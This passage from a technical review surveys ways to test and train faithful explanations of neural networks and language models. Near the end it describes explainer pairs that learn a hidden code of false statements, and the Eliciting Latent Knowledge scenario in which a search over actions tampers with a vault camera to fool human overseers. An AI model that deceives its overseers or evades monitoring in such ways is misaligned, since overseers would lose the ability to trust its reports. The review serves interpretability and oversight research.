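The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test examples. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new sentences were realistic. Applying that share to all 540 pairs leaves about 443, a success rate of 4.51%. This rate probably understates the problem, because the search counted only exact matches. However, Camburu and colleagues tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none, so ordinary users may rarely notice them.

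A contradiction shows that at least one explanation is unfaithful or that the system reached at least one answer in a faulty way, but it doesn't show which. A network might detect a dog in a photograph when asked about animals and miss it when asked about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both be faithful. In the system that Camburu and colleagues tested, the label depends only on the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label, and the contradictions are evidence of faulty decisions at least as much as of unfaithful explanations.

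Passing the test means even less. The cardinal explainer would pass it perfectly, because it never writes anything else about cardinals.

### Whether the explanation helps an observer

An explanation should help someone predict what the system will answer, but a sentence that gives away the answer would do that too. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained another language model, the observer, to predict the system's answer from the input and the explanation. During training they sometimes hid the input or the explanation, so that the observer could also predict from either alone. If it can predict the answer from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking the answer.

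The LAS score (for leakage-adjusted simulatability) is

LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

where the gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and on these the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 90% to 99%. On the other 100, it lowers accuracy from 75% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises by 6.6 points, but the LAS score is (9 − 15)/2 = −3.

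Hase and colleagues compared four systems built on the same T5 language model. Two are parallel, meaning one model is trained both to answer and to explain, and two are in series. In each pair, one explainer receives a label and the other doesn't. The in-series explainer with labels writes an explanation for every possible answer, and a classifier then scores each answer with its explanation. The tasks were labelling sentence pairs and answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

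| Source of the explanations | LAS, sentence pairs | Observer's accuracy | LAS, commonsense questions | Observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| Parallel, no label | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |
| Parallel, with label | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| In series, no label | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
| In series, with labels | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |

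The in-series explainers scored higher than the parallel ones in all four comparisons, though one difference is well within the margins of error. This fits the objection to parallel explainers. When explanations from the parallel explainer without the label didn't leak, they tended to mislead the observer. On commonsense questions, the parallel explainer with the label produced the observer's highest accuracy in the table, but its LAS score was indistinguishable from zero.

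But this adjustment for leakage is incomplete, because explanations in the leaking group still reveal the answer and the observer still gains from them. The cardinal explainer would get a positive score in that group whenever the observer found the photograph alone difficult. All of its explanations would leak, so the half of the score that could lower its result would be missing. The score is also imprecise when the non-leaking group is very small. Human explanations leak about 97% of the time on sentence pairs, so the remaining 3% determine half of the result.

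Hase and colleagues checked the automatic observer by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their results correlated with the observer's at 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for the gain on individual examples. They also found that people predict human answers better and models predict model answers better. A high score therefore means that the explanations help a language model predict the system, but they may help people less.

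Their results are a further reason to distrust ratings by crowd workers. Whether an explanation gave away the answer best predicted a high rating, and explanations that did were rated 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. The gain to the observer had no clear relation to the rating.

Hase and colleagues also trained for this kind of score by adding a loss that is low when the observer predicts the answer from the input and explanation together, and high when it can do so from the explanation alone. For the parallel explainer with the label, leakage on commonsense questions fell from 86% to 75%. With the more stable of their two training methods, LAS rose in three of four cases, but only one change was statistically significant.

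### Shared noise and shared features

If the explanation depends on the same computation as the label, anything that disturbs one should disturb the other. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* applies this idea to a single T5 model that writes a label and then an explanation.

The first test adds increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors that represent the input words, and measures how often the label changes and how good the explanations are. An explanation's quality is scored by how much it improves a separate model's accuracy at predicting the correct label. On commonsense questions, labels and explanations both held up until the variance of the noise reached 15, and both failed at about 20. When asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible reason at a variance of 15. At 20, it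 produced "a hamburger is a hamburger" and fragments of the question.

This is weak evidence of a connection. Noise strong enough to make the whole output nonsense will ruin both the label and the explanation, whether or not one depends on the other. Two separate networks of the same kind might also fail at about the same noise level. Even without added noise, the quality score was negative, at −0.9 points on sentence pairs and about −6 on commonsense questions, so on average the explanations made the separate model less accurate.

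The second, more specific test uses gradients to find which input words matter most for the label and which matter most for the explanation. It then hides the top 10, 20 or 30% of words for one output, retrains the model and measures how much worse the other output gets. In both directions, hiding these words did more harm than hiding random words. This held for sentence pairs and for two versions of the commonsense questions.

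Failing either test would be a serious problem, but the paper says that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, the cardinal explainer's sentence changes exactly when the label changes, so noise affects both equally, and any feature that matters for the label also matters for the sentence. An explainer can therefore pass by depending on the label without depending on the reasons for it.

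A test could detect the cardinal explainer's failure by keeping the label fixed while changing the evidence the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises one cardinal by its crest and another by the feeder, a faithful explainer should give different reasons for the two photographs. None of the four tests described here checks this, although researchers have tested trained language-model explainers in ways that come closer.

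### Measuring the link between the branches

Elton's reply to the objection keeps the parallel design but measures how the two branches are related. In the lung-nodule networks, the measurement would use the layer where the branches separate. For attribute A_j, the relatedness score is

R(A_j) = Σ_i MI(L_i, D) · MI(L_i, A_j)

where L_i is the activity of unit i in that layer, D is the diagnosis and MI is mutual information. The score is high when the units that predict the diagnosis also predict the attribute.

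Elton offers no experiments, but the bird example shows when the score works and when it fails. Suppose the layer has one unit for tree trunks and one for red heads, each active in half the photographs. The predictor uses only the trunk, and the explainer reports only the head. If trunks and heads occur independently, the score is 0, as it should be for a wrong explanation. But if the two units agree in 90% of photographs, each carries 0.53 bits of information about the other, and the score for "red head" is 1 × 0.53 + 0.53 × 1 = 1.06. An explainer that correctly reported the trunk would score 1 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.53 = 1.28. The score works worst when two features usually occur together, which is also when people are most likely to confuse them. Elton notes that the score describes associations in the data, not the flow of information through the network. Finding out which feature the predictor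 uses requires changing one without the other.

He also suggests training another model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If it is less accurate than the diagnosis branch, the diagnosis must depend on something that the attributes leave out. Equal accuracy would not prove that the diagnosis depends only on the attributes, since a different mechanism can give the same answers.

Sharing more layers between the two networks should leave them less room to diverge, but it didn't help enough in Hase and colleagues' experiment. Their parallel systems shared the entire T5 model and used one added word to switch between answering and explaining. The version without the label had the lowest score on both tasks. In FLINT, moving the explainer closer to the predictor's output made the explainer's attributes more likely to collapse into class labels.

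### Making the explainer the predictor

The FLINT paper suggests a more radical solution, which is to use the explainer as the classifier. There is then no second computation for the explanation to misrepresent. This would lower accuracy by less than four points on the paper's four main datasets.

In *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, Seo and Li designed a system around this idea. A deep network helps train a simple model, which makes the final predictions. The simple model consists of one linear model that sorts inputs into a few groups (no more than six in their experiments) and a separate linear model for each group. A doctor could read the coefficients to see which group a patient belongs to and which measurements affect the prediction for that group.

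The difficult part is finding useful groups, and this is what the deep network is for. Seo and Li first train it to form groups in which a linear model predicts well. They then train the simple model on

L = L_pred + λ · K(w ‖ v)

where w and v are the group probabilities from the deep network and the simple model, and K measures the mismatch between them. Training everything in one stage might not work, because the simple model would have to imitate groups that aren't yet useful.

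The table gives AUC on test data, where random guessing scores 0.5. The first column of results is for a version that still uses the deep network to choose the group.

| Dataset | Deep network chooses the group | Simple model alone | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Flowers | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.849 |
| Melanoma survival | 0.720 | 0.761 | 0.739 |
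| Parkinson's disease | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.801 |

Removing the deep network did not reduce AUC on digits but reduced it by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. The true drop on harder images is probably larger, because the competing networks were weak. A CIFAR-10 classifier as accurate as FLINT's would normally have an AUC well above 0.9. On the two medical datasets, the simple model was not significantly better than ordinary logistic regression, which is even easier to explain.

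Linear models work badly on raw image pixels, so Seo and Li used the outputs of learned filters as features, some of them from the deep network itself. The formula is readable, but its terms are things like "the strongest response of filter 87". The claim of a nearly transparent model is much stronger for the medical data, where the features are the original measurements.

### Computing the answer from the explanation

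The remaining option is to put the explanation in series, so that the answer can't be produced without it. When the explanation is a sentence, this can lower accuracy. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* includes a system that writes an explanation from the input and then predicts the answer from the explanation alone. The paper's figures imply that a model given only the input gets about 91% of sentence pairs right, and 69% and 62% on the two versions of the commonsense questions. The in-series system got 89%, 53% and 45% respectively.

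Better-written explanations would recover only part of this loss. Adding the original question even to human explanations raised accuracy by 6 points on one version of the commonsense questions and 12 on the other, because people write explanations to accompany a question, not replace it. Hase and colleagues' in-series systems gave the predictor both the input and the explanation without a significant loss of accuracy. But a predictor that receives the input can ignore the explanation, and then the original objection applies again.

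A predictor that receives only the explanation may still use it in an unexpected way. The explanations for sentence pairs largely follow templates, such as "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for a contradiction. The predictor could learn to recognise the word "simultaneously" and ignore the argument, so that the explanation causes the answer but the reason it gives plays no part. Lobet and Chiaromonte warn of the same problem with explanations that mark features. If the scores go through a complicated computation before they become a prediction, a reader can't tell what a high score means. They call an explanation "aligned" only if the model itself produces it, a simple operation turns it into the answer, and the features it refers to are interpretable.

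Contextual explanation networks, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared with LIME, come close to meeting these conditions. A deep network takes the input and returns an explanation in the form of a linear formula, which the system applies to a set of readable features. The formula is a weighted mixture of a few formulas that the system learns in training. When the system predicted poverty in Uganda, the deep network received satellite images, and the formula applied to 65 survey answers on topics such as water supply and building materials. The network nearly always chose one of two formulas, one mostly for towns and the other mostly for the countryside.

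This did not noticeably reduce accuracy in the tests. The error on digits was 0.73% or 0.76%, depending on the features, against 0.75% for an ordinary network. In the poverty task, accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 75.7% for a single formula applied to the survey answers. On film reviews, the error fell from 13.2% to 6.9%, but that baseline was weak, since similar networks had reached 8.1% in earlier work. The system needs no explanation labels, but it needs readable features for every input, which in the poverty task required a survey.

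The deep network that chooses the formula is still unexplained, and it could in principle determine the answer by itself. It could choose a formula with a large constant term that returns "3" whatever the features are, much as a selector can encode the answer in its choice of pixels. The noise experiment suggests that this didn't happen. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues made the readable features noisy, their system's accuracy fell, whereas a system that encoded the answer in the formula could have stayed accurate.

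Lobet and Chiaromonte's own system, PiNet, applies the same principle to images. A deep network computes a coefficient for each pixel, and the answer is

ŷ = a + b · Σ π(x) · z

where z contains the pixel values, π(x) contains their coefficients, and a and b are learned constants. The map of coefficients is the explanation. SENN has a similar formula but multiplies its coefficients by learned concepts, and Lobet and Chiaromonte object that this combines the outputs of two black boxes.

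A test of PiNets used artificial images of squares, circles and triangles, and the task was to say whether an image contained a triangle. One version had a very simple decoder, the part that turns internal features into the map. It classified the images accurately, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. The researchers think the early layers had already determined the answer and the decoder only passed it on to the coefficients. Once a network has detected a triangle, any map with a large enough sum will give the right answer, wherever its bright pixels are.

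"Alignment" is seriously limited as a guarantee because it covers only the final addition, and a complex step before the explanation can be as much of a problem as one after it. A decoder designed to preserve spatial structure produced much better maps, but the formula did not guarantee that improvement, which came from the architecture.

PiNets took about twice as long to train as an ordinary classifier. Their maps were better than those of Grad-CAM, a post hoc method, when neither method's cut-off for counting pixels was tuned. With the best cut-off, PiNets needed extra techniques, such as averaging ten networks, to match Grad-CAM. Adding the true maps for 25 images to the 800 class labels made the PiNet maps nearly perfect. The experiments provide little evidence about whether PiNets lose accuracy, because the task was easy and Lobet and Chiaromonte generally kept only networks that reached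 98% accuracy on held-out images.

More informative image-level labels can partly replace marked pixels. In a second experiment, a PiNet learned to estimate how many pixels of a satellite image were flooded, without being shown which ones. The overlap between its map and the true flooded area, divided by their combined area, was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a network trained on full maps.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the in-series approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The model has a layer of concepts just before its output, so the score of each possible word is an exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Amplifying or suppressing a concept changes what the model writes, whereas editing a parallel explanation would not change the output.

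The concepts need labels, and no suitable set of labels existed. Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator model to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The annotator replaces human labour, but its mistakes become part of what the concepts mean.

Steerling-8B's developers report that the concept layer causes a small loss in performance that doesn't grow with the amount of computing power used in training. They also report that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because those models used more computing power, it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

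The exact sum has the same limits as a PiNet's. It gives each concept's contribution to a word, but doesn't explain how the layers below determine how active the concept is. The remainder also contains whatever the 33,000 concepts fail to capture, and any part of the prediction that goes through it has no named explanation. Madsen and colleagues find that larger models route more of the prediction through the concepts.

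## Explainers for language models, with labels taken from the model

An experiment that tests an explanation can also produce explanation labels. If painting out the tree trunk in a photograph of a bird changes the predictor's answer, "trunk" is a good label for that photograph, even if every annotator would have written "red head". These labels describe the predictor instead of the bird, and a computer can produce thousands of them.

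Language models suit this approach because researchers can delete a phrase from the input or overwrite a hidden vector as often as they like, and an explainer that starts as a language model can already write. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on the results of three such procedures.

### Three ways to compute a label

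A language model splits its input into tokens, and each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. These vectors are called activations.

The first kind of question is what a particular direction in the activations responds to. These directions, called features, come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of parts, only a few of which are active at once. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good label is "city names". To automate the labeling, a language model called the simulator uses each candidate description to predict how active the feature will be at every token. The best description is the one whose predictions correlate most strongly with the real activity. For their main experiments, Li and colleagues took ready-made descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database.

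The second kind concerns what happens when an activation changes. The predictor is given "Paris is the capital of" with a short list of possible answers. The researchers replace the activations at one token, over a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what. The third kind concerns what happens when part of the input is removed. The predictor answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", then answers it again without the hint.

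All three use the same loss:

L = −log p(T(M, q) | q)

Here q is the question, M is the predictor and T(M, q) is the computed label, such as "the output would change to Italy". When a question refers to an activation, the activation vector replaces a word in the explainer's prompt.

Only the labels for the last two questions come from changing something and observing the effect. A feature description identifies the inputs that activate a feature, but a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

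### A copy of the predictor or a different model

Li and colleagues asked whether a model explains itself better than another model can. Their "self-explainer" is a fine-tuned copy of the predictor, which stays frozen. It is therefore a post hoc explainer, and they acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense.

The table shows the results for feature descriptions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the predictor. In the first column, another language model rates how well each description matches the database label. The other columns give 100 times the correlation between the activity predicted from the description and the real activity. They cover features held out from training, whole activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. The 0.8% rows are calculated from reported percentages of each explainer's final score.

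| Explainer | Match with label | Held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copy, 0.8% of the training features | 54 | 36 | 44 | 26 |
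| Qwen3-8B, 0.8% of the training features | 25 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Copy without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The copy does much better than Qwen, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, does as well as the copy. On the same text, Llama-3-8B's activations are 97% similar to the predictor's, while Qwen's are only 0.1% similar. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from representing things in the same format as the predictor. Li and colleagues also find that scores rise with this similarity. For the "aligned first" row, they fitted a conversion from the small model's activations to the large one's before training the explainer. Fitting it requires ordinary text but no explanation labels, and it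 raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

Factors other than the explainer's similarity to the predictor also matter. With Gemma-2-9B as the predictor, an explainer that was a copy of it scored 43.5 for matching the labels, while the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1.

When trained on 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, the copy reached 71 to 89% of its final scores. Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than the copy's. Li and colleagues conclude that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than the nearest-neighbour method, which returns the label of the most similar training feature. The table supports this, since the copy trained on 0.8% of the features beats the nearest-neighbour method's full-data score in three columns and comes close in the fourth.

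Some of the copy's early success was there before training, though. On whole activations, the untrained copy already had 87% of the final score, so reaching 89% is a small gain. The comparison somewhat favors the untrained copy, which was scored on the best of five attempts. Even so, the first 0.8% of the labels clearly helped in only two of the four columns.

Someone building a separate explainer should start with a copy of the predictor or a closely related model, or align the two models' activations first. An unrelated model would otherwise use many of its labels learning to interpret unfamiliar vectors.

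The labels also limit what the scores can show. The database descriptions scored 43.3 on held-out features, slightly below the copy that learned from them. When Li and colleagues checked 100 of the explainer's descriptions with the lowest rating, they attributed 43.5% to poor database labels and about 27% to unexplained errors by the explainer. For example, the database labeled a feature active on phrases like "rather than" as "technical terms" related to computing, while the explainer correctly identified comparisons and contrasts.

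The copy was also better at predicting the results of the other two experiments. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer got both the change and the resulting answer exactly right.

| Predictor and experiment | Copy | Other model | Copy without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, activation replaced | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, activation replaced | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
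| Qwen3-8B, hint removed | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hint removed | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen will answer without a hint by answering the question as Qwen would, including Qwen's mistakes. It doesn't need to inspect its own workings to do this. Even when the question concerned a replaced activation, the explainer made little use of the activation. A copy of Qwen trained without access to the activation still scored 59.9, more than Llama scored with it.

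Anyone with access to the predictor can also answer a question about a hint exactly by deleting the hint and rerunning the model. An explainer that is right 83% of the time would be more useful for questions that take many runs to answer exactly, such as which passages in a long document mattered. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

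### Explanations from models without special training

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes a similar comparison using the ordinary explanations that models write for users, with no explanation training. An observer, which is another language model, reads a case and the predictor's answer to it, such as whether a patient has heart disease. It then has to predict the answer for a real patient who differs in one or two features. It does this once without the predictor's explanation and once with it. The score is

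NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30%. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so all the models' explanations helped.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

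| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but another model's explanations provide 88 to 95% of the benefit. An observer gains mostly from reading a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model can write.

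The averages also include some bad failures. In about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction even with the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. All the tasks had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons.

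### When the predictor changes and the labels don't

A label computed from the predictor is correct for the predictor that produced it. If the same network also learns to explain, as in systems where one network writes both an answer and a reason, training can change its answers and make the labels outdated.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained a network this way. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the fall might be largest for "hate", so "hate" becomes the label. They also made two other kinds of label, a copy of the text with the chosen word blanked out and one with it replaced by a word that should reverse the answer, such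 as "love". They call these labels "pseudo-faithful" because there are no true explanations to learn from.

They trained two versions of the Tulu-2 model, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on 50,000 explanations and 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. An explanation counts as faithful if making the change it describes alters the model's answer. On the sentiment of short social-media posts, training raised the larger model's share of faithful explanations from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking one out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for substituting one. The computed labels for naming a word scored only 30.4% themselves, because removing a single word often leaves the answer unchanged.

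Training to name words also helped on tasks the model had not trained on, by 7.2 points for sentence pairs and 4.4 for news topics. It also helped with the other two explanation styles. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead of explanations brought no such improvement, so the gains seem to come from the explanations.

Training changed the predictor substantially. When the larger model was trained to name words, its accuracy rose from 71.2 to 78.8% on sentiment but fell from 81.4 to 65.3% on sentence pairs and from 81.5 to 59.7% on news topics. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The change in the predictor also makes their faithfulness scores harder to interpret, because a predictor that changes its answer more easily will get a higher score even if its explanations are no better. This might be why the substituted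 words scored 59.5% after training, when the labels had scored only 43.5%.

Doi and colleagues tested the explanations against the trained model's answers. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether explanations follow the model's behaviour from before or after training. Suppose that before training, Qwen3-8B answers A to a question with a hint and B without it, so the label states that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, the label is out of date, but a model that had only learned its labels would still report a change.

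Their loss is

L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term trains the explanation, e, on labels from the original model. The second penalizes changes in the model's answer probabilities from their original values, p₀. The same network answers and explains, but it is a parallel explainer in the sense that it explains in response to a separate question, so the explanation plays no part in producing the answer.

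Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The first task used multiple-choice questions with hints. The second used posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, with an instruction that presents the story in the first or third person. The third used requests that the model might refuse, with a description of the user's role. Before training, the explanations matched the model's behaviour in only 14 to 18% of cases.

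After training on the hint task, the model's explanations matched the original model's behaviour in 78.5% of cases and its own current behaviour in about 88%. When the two behaviours implied different explanations, the model's explanation agreed with its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for the posts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this closer match to current behaviour introspective coupling. Without the second loss term, the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current behaviour. The model's behaviour also changed more, with only about 54% of its training answers still matching the original model's, compared with 86% when the term was included.

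A likely reason is that the easiest way to learn the labels is to reuse the computation that produces the answers. The explanation then changes whenever that computation does. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in the model trained without the second term and 0.20 in the original. The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the effects were related only for copying in one direction.

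This partly answers the main objection to parallel explainers. Hase and colleagues' parallel systems also shared all their weights, yet their explanations often misled an observer. Those systems were trained on human reasons, which a model can imitate without using its own answer. The labels that Guo and colleagues used depend on what the model would answer, so using that answer helps the model predict them.

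### What the coupling depends on

Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's behaviour had become easier to describe by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain it. The copy matched the target explanations in 78.5% of cases, the same as the first model had managed for its own training labels, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. They also conclude that a model explains itself better than another model can. This is less convincing, because the copy's behaviour also changed during training, and it explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain. Another model without this tendency might have scored higher.

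They then varied how well the labels matched the model's current behaviour. At every training step they generated new labels, made a chosen share correct and filled the rest with random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct. At 60% or less, explanations fitted neither the old behaviour nor the new. The model's answers had drifted by about the same amount in every case, so coupling depended on how well the labels fitted its current behaviour.

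Labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with Qwen's own labels in only 53% of cases, which is too low to work under the 70% rule. Yet Qwen trained entirely on Llama's labels still explained itself better than it explained Llama, although its match with its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold is best treated as a result for one setting, because it comes from runs with a learning rate five times higher than usual, and random errors did much less damage at the usual rate. Llama's disagreements with Qwen also aren't random, which may make them less harmful.

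Labels could also become outdated if the model receives other training at the same time. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen the answers to invented nonsense questions, such as how to classify a "sorvian crystal", while training its explanations only on ordinary questions. Its explanations were right for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training could predict these answers only at chance level. In four other tests with more realistic data, including real conversations and warmer, more empathetic replies, the explanations again matched the model's changed behaviour better than its original behaviour.

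This could make it cheaper to monitor a model during development, because the developers wouldn't need new labels after every change. But the evidence has several limits:

- Each model learned one narrow task with fixed wording. Whether training on hints would help a model explain refusals is an open question.
- The original model has to respond to the cue in some cases and ignore it in others. Changes to a refusal were so rare in the refusal data that the explainer never learned to predict one.
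- A cheaper form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, produced coupling only when that set was large enough.
- At very high learning rates the model moved far from its labels, yet coupling became stronger. This contradicts the idea that agreement with the labels is what matters, and Guo and colleagues leave it unexplained.
- One model trained on refusals and general web text lost about 5 points on a mathematics test and 7 on a test of truthfulness. Another, trained on hints and conversations, lost at most about 2 points on any of the tests.

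Guo and colleagues also don't know whether the explanations would stay faithful if a model learned to deceive.

### Explainers that read activations

A separate explainer can avoid stale labels if the predictor is frozen. Several recent systems train a second language model to answer questions about a frozen predictor's activations.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes LatentQA, an early explainer of this kind by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. The frozen predictor reads a "control prompt" meant to give it some attribute, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers save its activations and train an explainer to answer questions about them, such as how the assistant will speak. A commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. The labels therefore reflect the prompt and would be the same even if the predictor ignored it. The survey lists generalisation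 to new kinds of activation among LatentQA's difficulties.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the method to many more kinds of training task and tests the explainers on tasks unlike those in training. The predictor is frozen here too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard recipe as combining LatentQA's conversations with yes-or-no classification and with predicting the text before or after a series of activations. The text-prediction task needs no explanation labels.

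According to the same paper, tests of these explainers can mislead because an explainer may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text alone. For example, an explainer asked whether the predictor represents a customer as angry might recover "this is the third time I've called" and infer the anger from those words. The answer would be right about the customer even if the predictor did not represent the customer's mood. The paper's improvements include better conversations, activations from several layers and tokens, and text that the predictor itself has written.

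An explainer may read the activations correctly and still report something the predictor never uses, such as the red head when the answer depends on the trunk.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses ordinary web text instead of labelled questions in the first stage of training. An encoder compresses the frozen predictor's activations into a small number of active concepts, and a decoder uses those concepts to predict the text that follows. An extra loss keeps concepts from falling out of use. The decoder's predictions have to go through the concepts, but the predictor's do not. Training the decoder to match the predictor's own word probabilities gave similar but slightly worse results than training it on the real text.

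Later systems weaken the case for starting with a copy of the predictor. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one explainer for several different frozen predictors. The explainer trains on saved activations, so the predictors don't have to be in memory. An adapter converts each predictor's activations into a form the explainer can use, and the paper finds the adapter essential for recovering facts about a specific input. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' result with aligned activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also uses an adapter to describe features from another model, and leaves that model unchanged.

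In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a small explainer based on Qwen3-4B did better on the activations of larger frozen models than explainers matched to those models. It first turns an activation into a general description, without access to the question that will follow, and its training is designed to reduce false statements. The result suggests that good training can matter more than matching the explainer to the model, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues' comparison, because the training method differs as well as the explainer model.

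Natural language autoencoders need no questions. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two train together while the predictor stays frozen. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both networks began as exact copies of the predictor, so they are first trained on summaries that Claude, another language model, wrote of the preceding text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that joint training encourages descriptions that keep the information needed for reconstruction. The quality of the reconstruction gives some measure of how much of that information they keep.

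A description can distinguish one activation from others without saying what it contains, so success at picking out the right activation is a poor measure of whether descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better than the descriptions at identifying what the same activations contained.

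The two networks can also develop a code, as selectors and listeners do. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known true descriptions. Pairs trained together consistently learned to use false statements that the reconstructor relied on, and two natural changes to the training did not prevent this. The remedy in the paper's title is to train the model being explained, which would mean the predictor is no longer frozen.

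## When people cannot check the explanations used as labels

Deleting a hint and rerunning a language model gives a correct label for whether the hint mattered. For other questions, no such experiment exists. Suppose a predictor has worked out that a security camera will show a fake picture, and the fake is good enough to fool everyone who watches. Then nobody can supply the correct label, "the picture is fake". In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an explainer for such cases, which they call a reporter. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what the predictor knows, meaning facts that its computation represents and uses. The activation-reading explainers for language models have a similar job.

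The report's example is a vault that contains a diamond and is monitored by a camera. A predictor receives the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the program may choose one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering somewhere in its hidden layers.

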